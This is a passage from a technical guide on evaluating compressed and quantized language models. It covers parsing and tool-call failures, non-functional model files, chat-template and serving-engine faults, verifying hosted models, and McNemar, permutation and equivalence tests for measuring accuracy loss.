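The baseline's rates matter as much as the compressed model's. If 5% of the compressed model's answers are unreadable, compression is a likely cause only when the baseline's rate is clearly lower.

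### Separating unreadable answers from wrong ones

When the scorer counts every unreadable answer as wrong,

accuracy = share of answers parsed × accuracy among parsed answers

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Baseline | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers parsed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Correct answers | 800 | 640 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 80% | 64% |
| Accuracy among parsed answers | 80% | 80% |

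The 800 questions with readable answers may be easier than the other 200, for example because hard problems need long solutions that hit the length limit. The last row is therefore not enough to conclude that compression damaged only the format. If the baseline got 680 of those 800 right, or 85%, the compressed model's 80% is a loss of five points on the same questions. Of the 160 correct answers lost overall, 40 would then come from questions with readable answers and 120 from questions with unreadable ones.

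An evaluator can rescore the 120 unreadable answers with a looser rule, or read a sample of them, to find out what went wrong. A correct number in the wrong place is a format error. If a solution stops halfway or repeats itself, the evaluator can't tell from it whether the model could have finished the problem.

The choice of questions can even reverse a comparison. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 order-processing tasks. Hu first ran each version without faults, then made a tool fail temporarily in the tasks that version had completed. With one of five prompts, the 8-bit version completed 19 tasks in the fault-free run and the 4-bit version only 10, so the two versions were tested for recovery on different sets of tasks.

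| Tasks and scoring rule | 8-bit success rate minus 4-bit |
|---|---|
| Each version's own qualifying tasks | −17.5 points |
| The nine tasks on which both qualified | 0 |
| All 20 tasks, with failure to qualify counted as failure | +28.3 points |
| All 20 tasks, with strict rules for the output | −15.0 points |

The 4-bit version looked better in the first row because Hu had tested it on fewer tasks. The strict rules put it ahead again because the 8-bit version submitted a calculation such as "200.0 * 0.5" instead of the answer in 30 of its 38 successful runs, against 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version. With this prompt, a firm whose software can work out such calculations should prefer the 8-bit version, and a firm whose software rejects them should prefer the 4-bit one. Scoring should follow the rules of the software that will receive the answers.

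### Tool calls and structured output after compression

An agent can make many more faulty tool calls after compression while its final score hardly changes. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on simulated telecom support, running each of 114 tasks four times. Quantizing the model to 4 bits with AWQ lowered its score only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

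The benchmark stops a run only after ten failed calls, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. In a system that stops after one or two errors, the gap would be closer to 16.7 points.

Only 0.18% of the compressed model's wrong calls used a wrong name that the original model had not also used. Compression made an existing fault more frequent, which is another reason to record the baseline's rate. The error rate rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task type, and in the second of these it rose only from 0.26% to 1.21%. At 8 bits, it did not rise significantly in any of them.

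When the software enforces a schema, a specification of the fields that the output must contain, a near-perfect rate of valid JSON is weak evidence that compression did no harm. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models on a company's production tasks after removing or merging experts. On brand and categorisation tasks with a schema, at least 99.9% of answers were valid JSON, so the failures were wrong answers. Elsewhere, one model's share of invalid JSON rose from 1.1% to 12.2% after 50% compression with the REAM method.

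The language of the output is also worth recording. When asked for descriptions in other languages, compressed versions of Qwen3-30B increasingly began with the English words "This domain", and the judge model rejected those answers. Answers that kept to the requested language passed 94.4% of the time, close to the original model's 95.8%. So most of the loss seems to come from using the wrong language, although the prompts answered in the right language may have been easier.

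Models also differ in how their tool calls fail. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. At 8 bits, two versions of the Polish model Bielik reached the right value on an arithmetic task, but the test software rejected most of their results. The larger version submitted a bare decimal number, while the smaller one made a malformed extra call and returned the wrong type of data. For coding agents, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization can preserve final accuracy while changing how the agent uses tools and how it fails.

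### Files that load normally but do not work

Some compressed files fail almost completely without any error message. In August 2026, Patodiya tested files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The sample was all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines, each at most 8 gigabytes and containing a model that can write code. Seven were non-functional, meaning they solved less than 10% of HumanEval+'s 164 programming tasks even though more precise versions of the same model worked. Six solved no tasks, and the other solved six.

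All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters: four of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of Phi-3.5-mini and two of Llama 3.2 1B. They produced text at normal speed. When prompted for a function that returns the length of a string, one Qwen version produced a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of it, but no working code.

Patodiya then rebuilt the Qwen and Phi files from the original weights with the same procedure, which uses no calibration text. All the stored weights matched, so none of the five files was corrupt. When Patodiya repeated the Qwen conversion with an importance matrix, which penalizes rounding errors more where activations are large, three of the four files recovered much of their ability.

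| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B file | Tasks solved without calibration | With an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 of 164 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The names are llama.cpp's labels for mixes of 2-bit, 3-bit and more precise weights. The library's 4-bit file solved 132 tasks, somewhat more than the best of these calibrated files. Phi-3.5-mini recovered less. A calibrated file from another publisher, with the same mix of bit widths, solved 34 tasks, while the library's 4-bit file solved 74.

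At each compression level, the Qwen file calibrated on Python code solved 6 to 13 more of the 164 test tasks than the one calibrated on Wikipedia text, although the two files' perplexities were within 4% of each other. Each difference is small for a test of this size, but all of them favoured code.

Bit width alone did not predict the failures. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked at all four levels after the same uncalibrated conversion. Patodiya also could not explain why the calibrated 2-bit file of the 3B model solved more tasks than the larger 3-bit files.

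The first version of the study wrongly concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective, after comparing the failing files with working ones from another publisher. That publisher had used an importance matrix, so the two sets of files came from different procedures. To tell a corrupt file from an unsuitable procedure, an evaluator has to rebuild the file with the same procedure. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, whose original weights require a licence. Another publisher's calibrated versions of them also failed, so the cause of their failure remains unknown.

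### What quick checks catch and miss

Patodiya found the seven files with a screen of 15 programming tasks, which takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card. In earlier tests of 24 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the 23 working versions had all solved the same 39 HumanEval+ tasks, and Patodiya used the first 15 of these. A working model should solve nearly all of them, so a short test can expose a broken file.

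A score below 9 warrants further testing. The screen marks a file as suspect if it solves at most 2 tasks while more precise versions of the same model typically solve at least 8. Patodiya then ran the suspect files on all 164 tasks.

Patodiya ran further tests on 66 files that had passed the screen and found none broken. Because the sample was small, as many as 22 of the 223 files it represents could still be broken. The screen also misses partial damage. The 2-bit file of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the screen's 15 tasks but only 10 of 49 other tasks, while a 4-bit file solved 28 of those 49. The screen tests only Python programming, so a file that passes may still fail at other work.

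Simpler statistics need no tests of the generated code, but they caught only some of the failures.

| Warning sign | Non-functional files caught | Other files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of outputs reach the length limit | 3 of 7 | 10 of 298 |
| Average repetition of at least 0.2 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 298 |
| Either measure at 0.3 or more | 4 of 7 | 6 of 298 |
| Perplexity more than 10 to 25 times the original's | 5 of 5 measured | Not measured |

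The files that the first three checks missed produced short, tidy answers that did not work. Perplexity was a better check. On Wikipedia text, it was 11.5 for the original Qwen model and 12.1 for the 4-bit file, but between 333 and 66,391 for the four broken files. However, Patodiya chose the threshold after seeing these results and did not measure how many working files it would flag. A moderately high perplexity is also hard to interpret, since the calibrated Q3_K_M file had about six times the original's perplexity and still solved 76 tasks.

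Comparing a file with its baseline cannot reveal a fault that both share. Each of the 12 files of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, including the 16-bit baseline, solved only 1 to 6 of the 15 tasks. The 16-bit file solved about 10% of HumanEval+, although the model's developers report 65.2% on the original HumanEval with their own prompt. The files lack a setting that controls how the software splits text into tokens, but other files without it worked, so Patodiya left the cause open. The developers' published score is a useful check on whether the baseline works.

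### Missing and misread chat templates

A model trained for conversation can fail badly when the markers around each message differ from those in its training. Patodiya tested two DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B files from another publisher. Neither file contained a chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. The 3-bit file solved 16 of 164 tasks and the 4-bit file solved 18. With the model's own template, they solved 98 and 101.

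The outputs reached the length limit 87% and 96% of the time, which was a strong warning sign. On the 15-task screen, 28 of the 30 answers from the two files continued into invented turns of the conversation. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily have blamed quantization.

Serving software can misapply a correct template. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on vLLM's blog, describes such a case with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a standard test, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM.

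The post's author built the prompts separately with the model's template and sent them to a lower-level interface that adds nothing to the text. Most of the failures disappeared, which traced the main fault to the way vLLM applied the template. vLLM had left out a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. Two smaller faults remained:

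- **Empty messages:** vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- **Tool-call labels:** vLLM's parser accepted only labels like "functions.search:2" and discarded whole calls when the model wrote "search:2". Old labels of the shorter kind in the conversation had led the model to copy them.

After corrections to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed validation, some because the model called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose.

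### The same file in two serving engines

The serving engine, the program that runs the model, can also have a fault that affects only one compressed version. Kübler and colleagues ran a published 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in the vLLM engine. Its accuracy across five benchmarks was 17.70%, compared with 57.15% for the original. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, accuracy fell from 89.09% to 12.75%. When they spot-checked the same file in another engine, Hugging Face's transformers, the drop was much smaller, so they concluded that vLLM probably had a bug.

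The result was suspicious even before the second test. The same publisher's 4-bit versions of two smaller models, with 8 and 24 billion parameters, lost only 1.7 and 0.9 points in vLLM, and larger models usually tolerate quantization better. Changing engines also normally makes little difference. For example, the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 42.43% in vLLM and 42.51% in transformers. Because the check was brief, the larger 4-bit model's true loss remains unknown.

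An evaluator who sees an unexpected collapse in accuracy can rerun a few dozen of the failed questions in a second serving engine. If accuracy recovers, the weights are probably sound. But users who have to use the first engine will still get bad answers until someone fixes it.

### Checking a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model cannot inspect the model file or the serving software, so they can only send requests and compare the replies with those of a trusted copy.

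Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* does this for tool calls. It sends 4,000 requests to each company that hosts Kimi K2 and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls with valid arguments. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. If precision is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official calls that the host also made, then

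trigger similarity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The corrected vLLM setup had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, which gives an F1 score of 83.57%. Repeated runs of the official service don't match perfectly either, because its replies involve chance. Those runs averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%.

The two measures detect different faults. In results from November 2025, Groq had a schema accuracy of 100% but a trigger similarity of 69.52%. Together's trigger similarity was above 80%, but only 71.96% of its calls had valid arguments. These results don't show whether compression, a template or something else caused the low scores, and the hosts may have changed their systems since.

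Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with the release of Kimi K2.6. The verifier first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. It then tests image input, tool calls and coding. It also runs the AIME 2025 maths problems, whose long answers can reveal quantization losses and memory-cache bugs that short tests miss. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot has not released the coding test, and its reference results are for its own models.

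Model equality testing works for any model from which the customer can get trusted samples, and it needs no answer key. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several outputs per prompt from the original model and from the hosted one. They then count the positions at which two outputs to the same prompt have the same token. If S is the average count for a pair of outputs, the test computes

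difference = S(original, original) + S(hosted, hosted) − 2 × S(original, hosted)

Suppose two outputs from the original model share 12 of 50 tokens on average, two from the hosted model share 13, and an output from the original shares 10 with one from the hosted model. The difference is 12 + 13 − (2 × 10) = 5. It would be about zero if both sources were the same model. To judge whether 5 could be chance, the tester shuffles the outputs between the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is at least 5.

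With 25 prompts and about 10 outputs for each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Such tests show whether outputs changed, not whether they got worse, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) points out. The host could have caused a difference by adding a watermark or training the model further. Finding no difference does not prove that the host runs the original model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on companies that resell access to models, warns that the result covers only the prompts and samples tested. A hosted model could pass on short English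 paragraphs and still make more errors in long tasks that use tools, so customers should draw the prompts from their own work.

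## Statistical tests for loss and for equivalence

If a compressed model scores two points below its baseline, it may be worse, or the gap may be due to chance in which questions were on the test. A test for loss calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. A benchmark with few questions can miss a large loss, so finding no evidence of loss does not show that the models are equally good. To show that any difference is too small to matter, an evaluator needs a second test, called an equivalence test, and has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

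### Testing for a loss

Suppose the original and compressed models answer the same 2,000 questions, and compression makes 150 correct answers wrong and 110 wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by (150 − 110) / 2,000 = 2.0 percentage points, and the flip rate is (150 + 110) / 2,000 = 13%.

The other 1,740 questions don't help to decide which model is better, because both models got the same result on each of them. The evidence is in the 260 flips. If the models are equally accurate over all questions of this kind, each flip is as likely to be healed as broken, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many broken answers as the test found. With b broken and h healed answers,

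p = Σ C(b + h, k) / 2^(b + h), summed over k from b to b + h

where C(b + h, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the flips. With ten flips, eight of them broken, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences have at least eight broken answers, so p is 5.5%. With 150 broken answers out of 260 flips, p is about 0.008. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect, so the test detects a loss here. It doesn't follow that the model has a 0.8% chance of being undamaged. The p-value starts from the assumption of no damage and measures how surprising the result would then be.

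Kübler and colleagues recommend this calculation, the exact one-sided McNemar test, for compressed models. Quinn McNemar's original 1947 test uses the statistic (b − h)² / (b + h), which is 6.15 in the example. Because the difference is squared, a net gain of 40 answers gives the same value as a net loss of 40. The one-sided version tests only for losses. This halves the p-value when accuracy has fallen, so the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

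A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. If accuracy fell from 76% to 74%, that method would give the difference a standard error of 1.37 points and a p-value of about 0.07, and the evaluator would miss the loss. The correct standard error uses the flip rate f and the accuracy difference d:

standard error = √((f − d²) / n) = √((0.13 − 0.0004) / 2,000) ≈ 0.805 points

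A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about 0.7 to 3.3 points. The loss is probably real, but it could be under one point or over three.

### Flips between runs of the same model

An unchanged model can also flip some answers from one run to the next. Kübler and colleagues ran the 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, always taking the model's most likely token. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the answers. Using a different serving engine, one graphics processor instead of eight, or an older type of processor flipped 2.4% to 2.8%, although in theory these changes have no effect on the answers.

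The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which token the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. When the command was repeated, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes long solutions.

The table compares these harmless changes with three kinds of quantization. The 8-bit cache version quantizes only the key-value cache, to FP8, and leaves the weights at 16 bits.

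| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Flip rate | Broken | Healed | Accuracy change (points) | p-value for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.3% | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| One processor | 2.4% | 302 | 305 | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| Older processors | 2.7% | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8 model | 8.7% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | 9.0% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
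| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | Below 0.00001 |

The FP8 model and the 8-bit cache flipped almost the same share of answers, but only the cache lowered accuracy. Broken answers made up 54% of the cache's flips, compared with just under 50% of the FP8 model's. An imbalance this small is convincing only because there were more than 2,000 flips.

Kübler and colleagues also report that the method can detect a loss of 0.3 points, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-bit cache. In that test, 453 answers changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, giving a p-value of 0.025. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the smaller model. They tested 13 compressed versions in three ways each, so one or two false alarms at the 5% level would not be surprising.

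### Fixed thresholds for accuracy and flips

Dutta and colleagues, who proposed the flip rate as a measure of change, described accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible and flip rates of 5% or more as significant. Kübler and colleagues treated these remarks as rules and found that both gave wrong answers. The accuracy rule missed the losses of 0.79 and 1.73 points in the table, although both are far too large to be due to chance. The flip rule flagged the FP8 model, which lost no accuracy.

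A 70-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit weights and activations passes both rules. Its accuracy fell by 0.61 points and only 4.2% of its answers flipped, but the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.00001. Larger models generally flipped fewer answers in this experiment, so the same threshold is stricter for smaller models.

An evaluator can measure how many flips a rerun causes and use that as the reference, although Kübler and colleagues argue that no principled threshold for flips exists, because even identical models produce some. The FP8 model flipped three to seven times as many answers as the harmless changes did, so quantization clearly changed its behaviour. This change matters to anyone who relied on the original model's particular answers, but the McNemar test cannot detect it, because the test responds only to an imbalance between broken and healed answers.

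### Combining several benchmarks

A model can lose ability on one benchmark and stay the same on the others. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations shows how much the conclusion can depend on how the benchmarks are combined. The counts come from Kübler and colleagues, and each p-value is for a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | Broken | Healed | p-value for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
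| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (science) | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 10 | 3 | 0.05 |
| All six | 577 | 549 | 0.21 |

**The pooled test** adds up the counts across all six benchmarks, as in the last row, and detects no loss. GPQA supplies only 21 of the 1,126 flips, so its losses barely affect the total, and gains on MMLU-Pro offset them. The test works best when the loss is small but spread across every benchmark, and it tends to miss a loss confined to one small benchmark.

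**The largest-drop test** looks for the benchmark with the strongest evidence of loss. It scores each one by

z = (b − h) / √(b + h)

GPQA has the highest score, 13 / √21 ≈ 2.84. The highest of six scores will often be fairly high by luck, so the test simulates a coin toss for every flip in every benchmark and records the highest score each time. The highest score was 2.84 or more in 1.4% of simulations, so the test flags the model.

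This test works best when only one benchmark is affected, but it becomes less sensitive as benchmarks are added. The score needed to detect a loss rises from about 1.64 with one benchmark to about 2.39 with six and about 2.80 with twenty, so a moderate loss on one of twenty benchmarks can go undetected.

**Fisher's method** combines the separate p-values into −2 × Σ ln p, which is 25.3 here. With six benchmarks, luck alone would produce a value at least that high 1.3% of the time, so this test also flags the model. Fisher's method can miss a loss on one benchmark when the other results are unremarkable. If five benchmarks each had a p-value of 0.5, it would detect a loss on the sixth only if that p-value were below about 0.0009, whereas the largest-drop test would detect it below about 0.0085.

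In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, Fisher's method ranked between the pooled test and the largest-drop test at detecting loss, whether the loss was on one benchmark or all. They suggest flagging a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which catches more kinds of loss but can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. Unlike the pooled test, Fisher's method and the largest-drop test give results that depend on how questions are grouped, such as whether MMLU counts as one benchmark or as 57 subjects, so evaluators should fix the grouping in advance.

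The science loss in the table may well be a false alarm. Another version of the same model, with both weights and activations quantized to 8 bits, lost 27 correct GPQA answers and gained 24, though the extra quantization should have made it worse. The total of 1,192 GPQA questions also equals the combined size of the benchmark's three published sets (198, 448 and 546 questions), which overlap. If the test included all three, it counted some questions two or three times, and the true p-value is higher than 0.004. Testing on new science questions would be the best way to check whether the loss is real.

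### Repeated runs and graded scores

Counting the same question more than once makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If an evaluator copied every result ten times, b and h would both be ten times as large, and the p-value could become tiny without any new evidence. The same problem arises with reasoning models, whose answers vary, so evaluators often run them several times on each question.

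Kübler and colleagues therefore average the runs for each question and compare the averages with a permutation test. If the two models are equally good, the difference on each question is equally likely to have either sign. The test randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each difference, recalculates the average loss, and repeats this many times. If k of m repetitions give a loss at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (m + 1).

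They applied this to gpt-oss-20b, with 24 runs per question on GPQA and AIME. An 8-bit cache lowered the average score by 0.16 points, well within chance (p = 0.39). Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000 lowered the score by 7 points, and the test detected the loss.

The permutation test also suits graded scores, such as how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 4-bit Llama lost about four points on such a score. Converting each score to pass or fail gave a p-value of 0.042. Using the full scores gave 0.00001, because a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 then counts as a loss, even though both scores would be passes.

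### Testing for equivalence

A high p-value in a test for loss may only mean that the test used too few questions. In a pilot experiment, Singh compared a quantized model with its original on 200 GSM8K questions and found no significant difference (p = 0.67). But 25% of the answers had flipped, so the 90% interval extended almost six points to each side of the measured difference. The quantized model could have lost several points of accuracy without the test detecting it.

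An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large, and checks whether the data rule this out. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest accuracy difference that will count as immaterial. The evaluator then usually runs two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more, and the other whether they rule out a gain of 2 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within 2 points.

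Both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval.

Loss and equivalence are separate questions, so all four combinations of answers are possible. The first row of the table is the example above, and the other rows have a flip rate of 12%.

| Questions | Broken | Healed | Measured loss (points) | 90% interval for the loss | Loss detected? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
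|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 | 110 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 122 | 118 | 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 13 | 11 | 1.0 | −3.0 to 5.0 | No | No |
| 20,000 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the loss is real but smaller than the margin. Someone who needs the compressed model's speed could reasonably accept it. In the third row, the measured loss is the same, but the test is too short to support either conclusion.

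The margin should depend on how serious errors are for the user. A firm that sorts emails might tolerate a loss of 3 points, while a hospital might not accept 1. An evaluator who sets the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

The number of questions depends on the margin m and the flip rate f. If the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is √(f / n). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors from the measured difference, and some extra room is necessary because that difference will rarely be exactly zero. Singh allows 0.842 standard errors for this, and setting the total equal to the margin gives

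n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √f / m)²

The median flip rate in Singh's collection of public results is 12%. At that rate, n is 1,855 for a margin of 2 points. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples n to 7,420.

Singh says that 1,855 questions give the equivalence test an 80% chance of success when the models are equally accurate, but the chance is actually about 60%. The figure of 0.842 in the calculation gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, and equivalence requires passing both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the requirement to about 2,570 questions. The original 1,855 is right if the goal is only to show that the compressed model is not worse by 2 points or more, regardless of whether it is better.

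A small real loss also increases the number of questions needed. If the compressed model is truly 1 point worse, only 1 point of a 2-point margin remains, and even the test for losses alone requires about 7,420 questions.

Singh used flip rates from public results to calculate the requirement for 11 groups of benchmarks. The table shows six of these groups, with figures from the original formula. The high flip rate is the 75th percentile across comparisons.

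| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Questions for 2 points | Questions for 2 points, high flip rate | Questions for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 4.4% | 681 | 928 | 2,721 |
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 | 1,538 | 2,777 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,035 | 2,993 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 3,068 | 4,735 |
| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 3,422 | 5,661 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 4,005 | 8,656 |

The test needs almost three times as many questions on MMLU as on GPQA, even though GPQA is harder. The number needed depends on how often the two models disagree, and typically 14.0% of answers flipped on MMLU, compared with 4.8% on GPQA. Harder questions don't necessarily raise the flip rate, because a question that both models get wrong doesn't count as a flip.

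These flip rates may depend more on the compressed models than on the benchmarks. The numbers of comparisons in Singh's table imply that all the MMLU results come from community files of 2023-era models, while all the GPQA results come from one vendor's newer releases. The newer files flipped far fewer answers overall, so testing them on MMLU might also require fewer questions. An evaluator should measure the flip rate between the two models being compared on a small sample, then use that rate in the formula.

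The benchmark also needs enough questions. MMLU has 14,042, which is plenty even for a 1-point margin at its typical flip rate. GPQA Diamond has only 198. At a flip rate of 4.8%, the formula gives it a margin of about 3.9 points, so it is too short to reliably show equivalence within 2 points.

A test for loss can use fewer questions if it keeps only those likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and dropped questions whose result never changed. The 6,807 questions they kept, out of 12,032, contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit cache. However, the same net number of lost answers is a larger percentage of a shorter test. If the shortened test kept every flip, a 2-point loss on the full benchmark would appear as about 3.5 points, so an equivalence margin would have to be scaled by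 the same factor.

### Most public comparisons show neither

Singh applied both kinds of test to the 1,707 public comparisons in which flips far outnumbered net changes. In about 71% of them, the data showed neither a difference in accuracy nor equivalence within 2 points.

| Result | Community files from 2023-era models | Releases from one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Difference detected | 371 (26.5%) | 19 (6.1%) |
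| Equivalent within 2 points | 68 (4.9%) | 53 (17.2%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals because eleven comparisons, like the last row of the earlier example, showed both a difference and equivalence.

The vendor's releases were more often equivalent to their baselines and less often detectably different, as expected from better compression. But a larger share of their comparisons were undecided, because smaller losses are harder to detect and the tests were often still too short to show equivalence.

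The undecided share would probably be lower if each comparison covered a whole benchmark. Singh counted each MMLU subject separately, and these subjects account for 1,311 of the comparisons with community files. A subject has about 250 questions on average, far fewer than the thousands usually needed to test a 2-point margin. Combining the subjects would settle many of these cases, but it could hide a loss in one subject.

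### Comparing precisions through OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests to many companies that host the same models, which seems to make it easy to compare precisions. A customer could send the same questions to one host that runs a model at 8 bits and another that runs it at 4. If the scores don't differ significantly, the customer might conclude that 4 bits is good enough.

The hosts differ in more than precision. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes OpenRouter's own benchmark results for DeepSeek V4 Flash in September 2026. DeepSeek's service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on TAU-Bench Airline, a test of tool calls. DigitalOcean, offering the same model, scored 75.3% and 58.4%. According to Moustafa, each host has its own optimizations, software for reading tool calls, and bugs. A 4-bit host with good software could therefore match an 8-bit host with bad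 software, which would hide a real loss from quantization. A software fault could just as easily look like a loss from quantization.

The benchmarks are also small, and TAU-Bench Airline has only 50 tasks. With a flip rate of 12% and one run at each precision, the 90% interval would be about ±4 points on GPQA Diamond and ±8 points on TAU-Bench Airline. Even if no difference between precisions were detected, the loss could still be several points. OpenRouter averages its results over 32 days, which reduces the randomness between runs but adds no new questions. The averages also don't show how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the McNemar test requires.

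Compression may change other aspects of a model's output before it changes accuracy. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared GLM 5.2 at 8 bits, served by its developer, with two quantized versions from other hosts. The quantized versions used 6% more tokens per problem, and some answers ran until they reached the token limit. Their outputs were also statistically distinguishable from the original's. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developers trained to run at 4 bits, behaved much more consistently on some of the same hosts. The hosts' software is therefore a less likely explanation for the problems with GLM 5.2, though still a possible one.

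A fair test of precision would run both versions with the same hardware, software and settings, and save the answer to every question. At a 12% flip rate, showing that the 4-bit version is less than 2 points worse would take about nine times as many questions as GPQA Diamond contains.

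## Building and reporting a held-out test

A statistical test can detect losses only on the questions it includes, so choosing the questions matters as much as the arithmetic. Suppose an online shop wants to run its customer support model at 4 bits (the example and all its figures are invented). The model uses the shop's help pages to answer questions in English and Polish, and it calls tools to look up orders, issue refunds and change addresses.

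### Setting the limits first

Before compressing the model, the shop sets a separate limit on the performance loss it would accept for each capability, so that good answers to easy questions cannot make up for failed refunds.

| Capability | Invented limit |
|---|---|
| Questions, in each language | Accuracy at most 2 points below the original model's |
| Tool tasks, in each language | Success rate at most 3 points below the original's |
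| Requests the model must refuse, in each language | Unsafe replies to at most 1% |

The last limit does not depend on the original model, because a refund to a thief costs the same whichever model approves it. The shop also decides in advance that if the 4-bit model breaks any limit in one language, chats in that language will stay on the original.

The test has to follow the rules of the live system. The shop hands a chat to a person after a third failed tool call, so a test task with three failed calls counts as a failure. A more lenient limit could hide the damage, as it did for Jang and colleagues. Like them, the shop uses another model to play the customer and keeps it uncompressed throughout, so that only the support agent changes.

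A held-out test should use the exact prompt that the model will be given in deployment. When Hu compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Qwen model on tasks that both could complete, the 8-bit version scored anywhere from 50 points lower to 35 points higher than the 4-bit version, depending on which of five prompts was used.

### Keeping calibration, selection and final data apart

The shop needs three sets of chats: calibration text from January to March to compress the model, selection data from April to choose between compressed versions, and final data from June to test the chosen version once. No customer appears in more than one set. Using the latest chats for the final test also shows how well the model handles new products and complaints.

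A random sample of chats shows typical performance but contains few rare cases. If 0.3% of chats involve fraud or someone else's personal data, a sample of 1,500 will include only about four or five. The shop therefore collects and scores these cases separately.

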